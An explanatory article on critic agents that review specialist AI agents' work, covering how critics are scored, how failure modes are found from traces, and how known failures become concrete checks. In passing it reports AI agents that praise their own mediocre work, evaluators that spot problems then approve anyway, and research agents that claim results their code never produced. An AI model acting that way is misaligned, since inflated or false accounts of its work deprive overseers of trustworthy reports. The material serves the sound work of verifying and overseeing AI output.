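# Critic agents built around a specialist agent's known failures, and whether review by a second model catches errors

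## What a critic agent is and how its work is scored

A critic agent is an AI model that checks another AI agent's work and reports the errors it finds. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a spreadsheet. The agent being checked is the specialist, which might write financial forecasts, computer code or research reports. Some critics have only a general instruction to look for faults. For others, the builders review the specialist's past work, identify the kinds of mistake it keeps making (its failure modes), and write the critic's instructions around those.

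Suppose an agent projects a company's revenue for the next five years, and its users notice that the growth rates tend to be too high. They set up a critic, tell it about this tendency, and give it the company's accounts. The critic then reviews each projection before anyone uses it.

In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), agents received workbooks of company accounts with blank forecast cells and had to fill in the cells without seeing other analysts' forecasts. One workbook showed Accenture's revenue rising from about $64.1 billion to $64.9 billion and then $69.7 billion in successive years, growth of 1.2% and then 7.4%. Five more years at the higher rate would raise revenue by 43%, compared with 6% at the lower rate, so a projection can use a correct figure from the accounts and still be far too high.

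Firms can already buy both a specialist agent and a critic agent. *Agents for financial services*, a May 2026 product announcement from Claude developer Anthropic, lists a "model builder" that creates financial models and a "valuation reviewer" that checks valuations against comparable companies, methodology and the firm's own standards. People still approve the work before it goes to a client.

A specialist may be too lenient to check its own work. An engineer at Anthropic, writing in March 2026 about agents that build software, found that they confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Having a separate agent do the grading did not remove the leniency, but tuning that agent to be sceptical was far easier than making the generating agent critical of its own work. The tuning still took several rounds, because early versions of the evaluator identified real problems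 and then approved the work anyway. This is one engineer's experience, not a controlled comparison, and a separate critic can still accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

### Generate, critique, revise

In the basic procedure, one agent writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and the first agent revises it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, distinguish three variants by the source of the criticism, which can be the same model under a different prompt, a separate model, or a tool such as a calculator or a suite of software tests. For the revenue projection, the tool might be a short script that recomputes each year's growth from the raw accounts.

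The procedure also needs a stopping rule, because a model told to find faults can keep finding them indefinitely. Huang and Zhou suggest a quality threshold or a cap on the number of rounds, and say that working systems usually use one or two.

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) spells out such a rule. Its critic returns one of three decisions on each recommendation:

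- "Accept" releases the answer together with a record of how the system reached it.
- "Revise" sends the work back with an instruction.
- "Escalate" gives a person the recommendation, the checks it failed and the least further information needed to settle the case.

If the answer still fails after the last round, the system escalates. Accepting the latest draft instead would let through any error that persisted through every round.

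In the running example, the critic might object that nothing in the accounts supports 12% growth a year. The specialist then either lowers the figure or adds its evidence, perhaps a large signed contract, and the critic reads the projection again. After two failed rounds, the projection goes to a human analyst.

### Critics, judges, tests and debates

A critic is an agent that lists errors in an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI to review computer code. It takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer, so a reader can check the comment against the passage.

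A judge usually gives a single answer an absolute score or picks the better of two answers, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes. A score of six out of ten for a revenue projection may be fair, but the specialist can't tell from it what to correct. A model that can judge an answer also can't necessarily criticise it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared how well models tell good answers from bad with how well they describe the flaws. The results suggested that even large models of the time had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not express as criticism.

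One model often does both jobs, listing errors and then giving a verdict of "sound" or "wrong". The manufacturing critic may also compute a quality score, but a recommendation is accepted only if it passes the explicit checks, however high its score.

A test runs code and applies a fixed rule. It might confirm that four quarters of revenue add up to the annual figure, or flag any growth rate above 20%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, says such checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. Model-based graders handle open-ended work better, but they cost more, vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. A young company growing at 60% will always fail the 20% test, whereas a critic can consider why it is growing so fast. Google's *Critic Agent* (2025), which announced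 a critic inside the coding agent Jules, makes the same distinction, calling the critic "not just another linter or test" (a linter is a program that scans code for suspect patterns). A critic can also run a test and interpret the result.

In a debate, several models answer the same question and argue over their answers until they settle on one. None of them has the fixed role of finding faults in a specialist's work. Council, a mode of Microsoft's report-writing agent Researcher, loosely resembles a debate. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026), an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report, and a judge model then evaluates both.

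### Where the critic acts

Researcher also has a mode called Critique. According to Microsoft, GPT writes the report and Claude reviews it to improve its structure, completeness and citations before the user sees it. The Jules critic likewise reviews every proposed code change before the agent finishes. Because no person checks the critic's objections before they affect the work, a wrong one may make a sound draft worse.

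A critic can instead advise a human reviewer. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a pre-filled review, and the contractors often kept some comments and deleted others. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also included more invented ones. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

The third use is training, where the criticism shapes later versions of the specialist. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) the critic receives the task, the agent's attempts and the official final score, and must return one or two suggestions with no praise. Unlike a critic reviewing a five-year forecast, that critic knows how the attempt turned out.

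The same critic may not suit every use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI handles this for its coding agent Codex. The checks used in training are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes them oversensitive. For the reviewer that engineers see, OpenAI chose to miss some mistakes in order to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many.

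### Catch rate, false alarm rate, precision and Youden's J

Scoring a critic requires a set of outputs whose correctness someone has already settled. For revenue projections these could be old forecasts for years that have since ended, along with a rule for how large a miss counts as wrong. Four measures then follow from simple counting:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the critic flags. Many papers call it recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate.
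- The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the critic flags, also known as the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of the critic's flags that fall on wrong outputs.
- Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests, is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate.

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 revenue projections, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 70 of the wrong ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones, so its catch rate is 70%, its false alarm rate is 20% and its J is 0.5. Only 70 of its 250 flags, or 28%, are right. An analyst who works through them may well conclude that the critic is useless, even though only 30 of the 750 projections it passed, or 4%, are wrong, compared with 10% of all the projections.

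Both figures depend heavily on how often the specialist is wrong. In the table, the critic's two rates stay fixed and only the number of wrong projections changes.

| Wrong projections per 1,000 | Caught | Sound ones flagged | Flags that are right | Errors among passed projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 14 | 196 | 6.7% (14 of 210) | 0.8% (6 of 790) |
| 100 (10%) | 70 | 180 | 28% (70 of 250) | 4% (30 of 750) |
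| 400 (40%) | 280 | 120 | 70% (280 of 400) | 20% (120 of 600) |

With a careful specialist, fourteen in fifteen flags are false alarms, even though the critic is no worse than before. With a poor specialist, most flags are right, but one in five of the projections the critic passes is still wrong. Holding the critic's rates fixed is a simplification, because a specialist that suddenly errs four times as often is probably making new kinds of mistakes, and the critic may catch those at a different rate.

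This dependence makes precision figures from test sets hard to apply to ordinary work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) pairs every wrong piece of code with a correct one in its reviewing experiment, so half the items are wrong. The critic in the example would reach a precision of 78% on such a set.

Catch rate alone is also misleading because a critic that flags everything catches every error. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review* (2026) cites Mahmud's RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, so their catch rates were nearly the same. But the share of correct designs that models wrongly rejected ranged from 2% to 59% across all twelve.

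J combines the two rates in one number. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that flags at random, or flags everything, or flags nothing. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges because, unlike precision, it does not change with the share of wrong work. They derive it from the share of outputs that a judge flags:

share flagged = catch rate × share wrong + false alarm rate × share sound

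In the example, the critic flags 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 25%, of the specialist's outputs, while the true error rate is 10%. If the error rate rises ten points to 20%, the flagged share rises only five points to 30%. The ratio of the second change to the first, 0.5, is J.

J has a limitation for anyone who has to deal with the flags, because it gives a percentage point of catch rate the same weight as a percentage point of false alarm rate, however many items each represents. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which violated a policy. Judge A caught 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and Judge B caught 47 with 69. Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, and is the right choice for their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. For a team that must investigate every flag, choosing Judge A would mean 16 more catches but also 64 more false alarms.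 Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed violation is.

Trębacz and colleagues put those costs into a formula for whether a comment is worth making:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a flag on a revenue projection takes an hour and that a false alarm does no other harm. At 28% precision, checking the flags saves time overall if each real error they uncover saves more than about three and a half hours. At 6.7% precision, each real error must save about fifteen hours. The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on whether a false alarm or a missed error does more harm. Huang and Zhou describe a system for hospital emergency departments whose critic deliberately leans towards rating patients as more urgent, because sending a critically ill person to the waiting room is much worse than seeing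 a healthy one too soon.

All these measures count a flag as right whenever the output is wrong, even if the critic has named the wrong fault. For example, a critic could get credit for flagging an inflated projection when it had objected only to a mislabelled column. To guard against this, McAleese and colleagues recorded whether a critique mentioned a bug they had specified beforehand, and separately whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

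### Two questions for the evidence

The catch rate and false alarm rate measure how well the critic tells wrong work from right, provided the work has reliable labels.

The rates don't show whether acting on the critic's objections improves the final result, because a specialist can respond to a correct objection with a bad revision, or give up a sound figure after a mistaken one. *RealCritic* (2025) therefore evaluates a critique by the correction that comes with it. Figures from deployed products often don't directly measure either the critic's accuracy or its effect on the final result. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which shows that engineers take the comments seriously but not how much the code improved. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post from the launch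 of Critique, reports a gain of 7.0 points on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. That gain is over Perplexity Deep Research, a rival product that differs from Researcher in much more than the lack of this critic. Running the same specialist on the same tasks with and without the critic, then comparing the finished work, would isolate the critic's contribution.

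## Finding out how the specialist goes wrong

Developers have to identify a specialist's failure modes before they can build a critic around them. They call this error analysis, and most of it is reading. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure that starts from the specialist's past work and produces a list of named failure modes with a count for each.

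### Reading past work

The evidence of how a specialist goes wrong is in its traces. A trace is the complete record of one run, including the instructions, the documents the specialist opened, its calculations and its final answer. For a revenue projection, it would include the company's accounts and the workbook with its formulas. The full trace is needed because some failures don't show in the final answer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes research agents that report results their own code did not produce, or methods their logs show they never ran.

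Someone who knows the subject then reads at least 30 traces and writes a free-form note on each, before looking at any suggestions from a model. Husain and Shankar recommend starting with the first thing that went wrong. If the specialist copied last year's revenue from the wrong row, every figure based on it will be wrong too, and noting each one would count the same mistake several times.

The next step is to group similar notes into failure modes and count them. Reading continues until new traces stop revealing modes or changing existing ones. A model can help by searching the remaining traces for likely instances of each mode. Husain and Shankar suggest a working pool of about 100 varied traces. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) drew its first list of failure modes from 50 randomly chosen runs of a coding agent.

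Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to list an agent's failures before reading its output. Andrew Ng's letter *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1* gives the example of an agent that enters invoices into a database. The agent might misread the due date or the amount, confuse the payer's address with the biller's, or get the currency wrong. Because so many errors are possible, Ng finds it more effective to build a quick prototype and see what it gets wrong.

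The sample should also include sound work, because a fault that is equally common in good and bad outputs makes a poor target for a critic. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined discussions in which several models tried to agree on an answer. Of 500 discussions that ended correctly, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed discussions, so a critic that objected to every reasoning error would have flagged both groups equally often. But the models agreed too early in 20% of the successful discussions and 71% of the failed ones.

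### Checking that two people label alike

Once the failure modes have names and definitions, two people label the same traces independently. If they disagree about which projections show "growth not supported by the accounts", instructions that tell a critic to look for it will probably be unclear too.

The obvious measure is the share of traces on which they agree, but it misleads when a label is rare. Suppose each analyst applies the label to 10 of 100 projections, and only 2 projections are on both lists. They agree on those 2 and on the 82 that neither labelled, which gives 84% agreement, although they mostly disagree about where the fault is. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

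kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, so kappa is only 0.11. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two judge models similarly agreed 80% of the time on the label "wrong reasoning", but kappa was 0.17.

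*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) gives complete figures for one label, which marks answers to maths problems where a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. A Claude model and native speakers of eleven languages each applied the label to 142 wrong answers.

| | Person: yes | Person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Model: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
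| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The model and the people agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, or 50.7%. The model answered "yes" 66.2% of the time and the people 36.6%, so by chance both would answer "yes" on 24.2% of the items and "no" on 21.4%, or 45.7% in total when calculated from unrounded figures. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09, which means they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

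In Beesetty's study, a second group of native speakers relabelled the same answers, and on the 121 where both groups gave a definite judgement, their kappa was 0.659. This showed that the label was usable and that the main problem was the model's prompt. When the same model received the human labellers' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that it could label definitely. With only one human labeller per language, Beesetty might have concluded that the label was too vague to use.

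Some of the disagreement also came from translation errors. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems had lost a clause, so the models correctly solved a different problem from the one in the answer key, and the labelling model labelled this a reasoning failure. Beesetty found the defect by reading the items on which the labelling model and the people disagreed, which is worth doing before rewriting any definitions.

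So a model can't simply replace the second human labeller. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) used a model as one of its two main labellers and obtained kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 for the type of failure, but it treats these kappas as auxiliary evidence and also had a second person label a sample.

People find it harder to agree on where a failure began. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experienced developers reached a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) of 0.72 on which agent had caused a failure and 0.64 on which step. For written how-to procedures, *How2Everything* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.307 on the location of the first failure. Noting the first error is a good way to discover failure modes, but its location may be too unreliable to use as data.

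### Ranking the modes

A builder can't write checks for everything at once, so the modes need an order of priority. Multiplying frequency by cost gives one. The figures in this example are invented:

| Failure mode | Cases per 100 projections | Cost per case | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled column | 30 | $200 | $6,000 |
| One strong year's growth carried forward | 12 | $50,000 | $600,000 |
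| Figures in the wrong currency | 2 | $400,000 | $800,000 |

The most common failure mode comes last by a wide margin. The order of the other two is much less certain, because two cases in 100 are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

The frequencies also depend on how the labeller handles traces with several faults. In Beesetty's study, half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, and the software assigned each failure to the first category that matched. Changing only the order in which the software checked the categories moved one category's share of failures from 26.4% to 76.4%. For the ranking, it is safer to go back through the traces and mark every failure mode each one shows.

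### MAST, a worked example

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) followed much the same procedure on a large scale. They studied systems in which several agents divide up a task, for example as the programmer, reviewer and tester of a simulated software company. Six experts read 150 traces from five such systems, stopping when they found no new kinds of failure. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and the work took each expert over 20 hours. The result is MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three groups.

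Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the list. Their agreement (kappa) reached 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but they had spent hours settling the definitions together and labelled only a handful of traces. Human agreement was 0.79 on two systems that were not used to build the list.

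The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to label all 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.58 when it had only the definitions and 0.77 when it also had worked examples. Even with the examples, it found only 77% of the failures the experts had marked, so the shares below, which come from its labels, are approximate.

| Group | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
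| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
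| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The verification group matters most to anyone building a critic. Systems with an explicit verifier generally had fewer failures, but many verifiers made only superficial checks even when told to be thorough. In one case, agents wrote a chess program, and the review confirmed that the code compiled but didn't check it against the rules of chess. The program was unusable. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised that system's success by 15.6% on a set of 30 programming tasks. Gains elsewhere were smaller. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of the research, reports that changing the structure of the same system raised its accuracy on another programming benchmark from 89.6% to 91.5%.

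Most of the MAST traces come from older models such as GPT-4o, but with newer models, bad checking is still much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST list to agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeating steps, the most common MAST mode, was nearly as common in successful runs (59%) as in failed ones (71%).

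### Telling a bias from scatter

MAST would not identify an inflated growth rate, and reading projections one at a time may not either, because each of ten forecasts can look defensible while the ten together are too high. Detecting this bias requires comparing forecasts with outcomes and recording each error as positive if the forecast was too high and negative if it was too low.

Here are ten invented forecasts of annual revenue growth, in per cent, with errors in percentage points:

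| Company | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| B | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 15 | 6 | +9 |
| D | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| E | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| F | 20 | 13 | +7 |
| G | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| H | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| I | 14 | 8 | +6 |
| J | 11 | 12 | −1 |

The errors add up to +30, so the mean error is +3.0 points. An unbiased specialist could also be 3 points too high on average in one small sample, so the question is how easily that would happen by luck. A *t*-test answers it in three steps:

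1. Measure the spread of the errors. Subtract the mean from each error, square the results and add them up, which gives 128. Divide by 9 (one less than the number of forecasts) and take the square root. The result, the standard deviation, is 3.77.
2. Divide by the square root of 10. The result, 1.19, is the standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary from one sample of ten to the next.
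3. Divide the mean error by the standard error. The result is *t* = 2.5.

With ten forecasts, an unbiased specialist would produce a *t* above 2.26 or below −2.26 only 5% of the time. The *t* here is above 2.26, which is reasonable evidence of a bias, but the size of the bias is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.7 points. Counting signs would have been less informative, because seven of the ten errors are positive and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

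The average miss, ignoring signs, is 3.8 points, but this figure doesn't show whether the forecasts are biased. Another specialist could miss by the same ten amounts with its overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. Telling that specialist's critic that growth rates run too high would be harmful, because many of the forecasts would already be too low. Even for the biased specialist, subtracting 3 points from every forecast reduces the average miss only from 3.8 to 3.2. The remaining error is scatter, and reducing it requires better evidence about each company.

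The test assumes that the errors are independent, but forecast errors often aren't. If all ten outcomes come from a recession year, the forecasts may all be too high for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than one forecast. The five yearly errors in a single projection are not independent either. Splitting the forecasts by type of company also helps, because a specialist that is too optimistic about young companies and too pessimistic about old ones can have a mean error of zero.

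### When outcomes take years to arrive

Nobody can fully score a five-year projection until the five years have passed. In the meantime there are several substitutes, all with drawbacks.

One way to find the specialist's errors is to give it old accounts and compare its projections with what happened next. But the underlying model's training data may cover those later years, so the projections could reproduce known outcomes. Removing the company's name helps only partly, since distinctive figures can still identify the company. Using years after the training data ends avoids the problem but leaves few outcomes to compare.

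Another option is to score the first year, or even the first quarter. Small early errors matter because they compound. If a specialist projects growth of 10% a year and the company grows at 7%, the revenue figure is about 3% too high after one year and 15% too high after five. However, early results won't expose a specialist that gets the first year right but fails to let growth slow down later.

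A team can also track how the specialist revises its projections. If it projects 2030 revenue every quarter and the figure nearly always goes down as new accounts arrive, the early projections were probably too high. Comparing the specialist with human analysts is even quicker, but it only measures disagreement, and the analysts may be too optimistic themselves. Whichever substitute the team uses, it should store every projection with its date so that it can later check the substitute against the real outcomes.

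### Automated discovery of failure modes

Because reading traces is slow, several groups in 2026 built systems that propose failure modes automatically. They validated the results in quite different ways.

Pitre and colleagues generated their list from 3,211 failed discussions. To test it, they had annotators describe what went wrong in 200 of the failures before seeing the list. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% fitted one of the list's specific labels. This is good evidence that the list covers what people notice, though broad labels make a good fit easier.

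*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which writes a new list of failure modes for each system from that system's own traces. It accepts a list once four model annotators apply it consistently, which shows that the definitions are clear but not that they are correct. The researchers therefore also compared its labels with those of four human experts on 117 traces. Agreement on the broad area of failure reached a kappa of 0.682, against 0.516 when the same models used a list that people had written for those traces. Across lists for six domains, an average pair shared only 14% of the modes that appeared on either list.

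A proposed failure mode may also be a one-off. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by building new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change everything else. It counts an error as systematic if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks. For the revenue specialist, one could prepare accounts for three more companies, each with a single exceptional year, and see whether the specialist again carries that year's growth forward. ProbeAgent produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures. People accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

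The most practical test of a list of failures is whether it helps someone improve the agent. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes patterns from a small sample of traces, then checks each one against every trace. In one analysis of agents using Python to answer expert-level questions, it found that in 94 of 112 wrong answers, the code had run without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. When experts used its reports to modify an agent's instructions and tools, performance rose by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the best rival system's reports.

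A failure list tailored to one agent may help only slightly more than a general one. In one AdaMAST experiment, a coding agent reviewed its own work at set points. It solved 60% of 50 tasks with free-form reflection, 68% with the general MAST list and 70% with its tailored list, a difference of one task between the two lists. With a different agent and three runs, the gap between the lists was 3.3 points.

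### What the list can miss

A failure mode that affects 1% of projections has a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 30, and a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. It takes about 300 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading until nothing new turns up can still miss rare modes, because a long run of familiar faults is what a reader would expect to see if the remaining modes were rare. Searching user complaints and the largest known misses can uncover some of them, but traces found this way should stay out of the frequency counts because they would make rare faults look common.

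The list also describes only one version of the specialist. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that systems' typical failures differed depending on the model they used, so replacing the model means reading a new sample. Changing the instructions and tools can also change how the specialist fails. During one AdaMAST run, in which software repeatedly rewrote an agent system, 12 of 28 failure modes stopped appearing.

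A model that labels the traces may overlook mistakes it would make itself. The evidence for this is indirect. When AdaMAST replaced a panel of different models with four copies of GPT-5.4, agreement with the experts fell from 0.682 to 0.625, but the paper did not test whether the copies were especially likely to miss the kinds of error GPT-5.4 makes. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee reliable labels either. In Beesetty's study, a DeepSeek model and the Claude model, both using the original prompt, agreed with each other (kappa 0.333) more than either agreed with either group of people (at most 0.094). To find out what a labelling model overlooks, a person has to read a random sample of the traces in which it found nothing wrong.

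## Turning known failures into checks

Each failure mode on the ranked list has to become an instruction that a critic can carry out. One example is "one strong year's growth carried forward". A company's revenue might grow by 2%, 3%, 1%, 2% and then 9% in successive years, and the specialist then projects 9% a year for the next five.

### The four parts of a check

A check for this failure mode needs a claim to test, evidence to fetch, a rule for objecting and a form for the report.

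| Part | In this check |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | The projected growth rate has support beyond the latest year. |
| Evidence to fetch | Six years of revenue, taken from the accounts and not from the projection, plus any document the projection cites as a reason for faster growth |
| Rule for objecting | Object if the projected rate is more than 3 points above the average of the four years before the latest one, and no cited document explains why the faster growth should last. |
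| Form of the report | The cells concerned, the figures that conflict with them, where those figures come from, and what would settle the objection |

The critic would report that the growth row uses 9%, that the four earlier years averaged 2%, and that the projection includes no evidence to explain the difference. The specialist could settle the objection by lowering the rate or citing evidence. The 3-point threshold is invented. A builder would choose a threshold by testing several on old projections and counting how many bad projections each one catches and how many sound projections it flags.

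The instruction "be critical" doesn't specify which figures the critic should compare. A review that only criticized the layout or called for more scenarios would still follow the instruction.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, measured how much a more specific instruction helps. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers, for example by changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in the abstract but not in the results. Two older, freely downloadable models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They caught 22.2% when also told to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the descriptions of figures against the figures. Alharbi gives no false alarm rate, so the more specific instruction may also have led the models to object to more passages that were correct.

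The wording of a check can come from past errors. In *BugScope* (2025), a reasoning model studies real bugs of one type and writes two guidelines, one on which code to retrieve and one on what to look for. For bugs caused by an unexpected zero, the first guideline is to collect all the code that contributes to a variable's value. The second is that a variable may be zero if zero is a boundary of its permitted range, even if no line sets it to zero.

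The form of the report can affect accuracy as well as convenience. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), the chip-design benchmark on which most models caught nearly every fault, asking for the reasoning before the verdict produced the largest improvement. The reasoning still needs checking, because it can be wrong even when the verdict is right. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), when GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty code on one set of programming tasks, it described the symptom correctly 98.2% of the time but named the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time, so a programmer who trusted the explanation would often have looked for the wrong fault.

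The review template in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) has useful fields for location, description, type, severity and suggested fix. An objection with every field filled in can still be wrong, but an analyst can dismiss it in seconds if it points to particular cells.

A check should also allow the critic to say nothing. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, tell their critic to assume a coding agent is on track unless there is clear evidence of a problem. Their reason is that needless interventions make the agent doubt its work and go round in circles.

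### Which checks belong in ordinary code

Many known failures can be checked for without a model. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses the least resource-intensive mechanism that can settle each question. Ordinary code can check sums, confirm that every amount is in the same currency and unit, and find blank years. A model is needed to judge whether a signed contract supports faster growth, or whether a conclusion goes further than its evidence.

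Nam and colleagues wrote 21 such checks for medical papers and tested them on 27 planted defects. The code found all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean versions, while a general-purpose model with a single review prompt found 11. The comparison favours the code, because many of the defects were in places such as analysis scripts and reference files and didn't show in the prose the model reviewed. Because the defects were planted, the test also doesn't show how many of an author's own mistakes the code would find. Coded checks can also be wrong, and one raised a false alarm during the paper's demonstrations because its rule made a mistaken assumption.

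In *The Monday Morning Agent* (Ismay and Smith, 2026), a second agent reviewed an analysis of a claim about football and caught errors that changed the meaning of a result even though the counts were right. Similarly, the 9% growth in a revenue projection might be calculated correctly but come mostly from buying another company, which won't happen every year.

A single check can use both code and a model. For the growth check, code would calculate the past rates, a model would read the cited documents and answer whether they explain the increase, and code would then apply the rule. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for checking the claims in scientific papers, provides some evidence for leaving the last step to code. The system normally used a program to turn its findings into a status for each claim. When a language model did this instead, given the complete rules, the rate at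 which the system wrongly treated claims as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share of known issues it found fell from 76.4% to 71.3%.

### What the critic should see

If the critic receives only the projection and not the user's original request, it can't check whether the user asked for an optimistic scenario, in which 9% might be reasonable. The argument against giving it more is that it may adopt the specialist's view of the task. But the request and the specialist's reasoning are separate documents, so a builder can supply the request without the reasoning.

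Writing acceptance criteria in advance stops the critic from applying a new standard in each round and lets the specialist work towards the same criteria. But a projection can meet every written criterion and still be poor if nobody thought of the relevant one.

A critic needs access to the tools and data its checks depend on. For example, it can't check a number against a company's accounts unless it can open them. Removing the literature search from *FactReview*'s system lowered the share of issues it found by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other source of evidence did. Critics without access may also invent the evidence. Half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote from text alone described figures the models had never received.

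More material doesn't always help. Alharbi's models caught fewer errors when they did receive the figures. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, tested reviewers on 1,438 code changes and measured the share in which at least one comment led to the same correction as a human reviewer's comment. Adding the surrounding function and similar code from the same task raised this share from 21.83% to 25.59%. Adding definitions and other uses of the changed code brought no further gain. Combining comments written with and without the extra material raised the share to 28.00%, so the material had also caused the reviewer to miss some problems.

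**Reference answers** are the most direct evidence, but a team projecting revenue for 2030 doesn't have the correct figure to check against. They are mainly useful for training and testing critics. Even then, a critic that compares work with a single reference answer may reject a different answer that is equally good.

### Advice or veto

A critic's recommendation can be advice, or it can take effect automatically. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared two rules for when it takes effect, applying both to the same recommendations. In one set of tasks, a model chose among seven portfolios of public projects, and a second call to the same kind of model reviewed the choice. The portfolio had to stay within a budget and cover enough of a protected group, and the best one was whichever met both requirements with the largest public benefit. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation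 always replaced the original choice. Under the narrow rule, it did so only if code could confirm that the original choice broke a requirement and the replacement didn't.

In a similar set of tasks about choosing policies, the broad rule turned 85 of 96 correct proposals into worse ones with each of the two models tested. The narrow rule can't make a correct proposal worse, and on these tasks it replaced proposals that violated the requirements with the best option as often as the broad rule did. It also can't improve a proposal that meets the requirements but isn't the best. On the portfolio tasks, this limit lowered its performance on such proposals by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

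The better rule therefore depends on how often the specialist is already right. Among portfolio proposals that broke no requirement, the narrow rule gave more correct results only if the share that was already the best choice exceeded 46% with one model or 68% with the other. These were small models on synthetic tasks, so the thresholds won't carry over to other systems.

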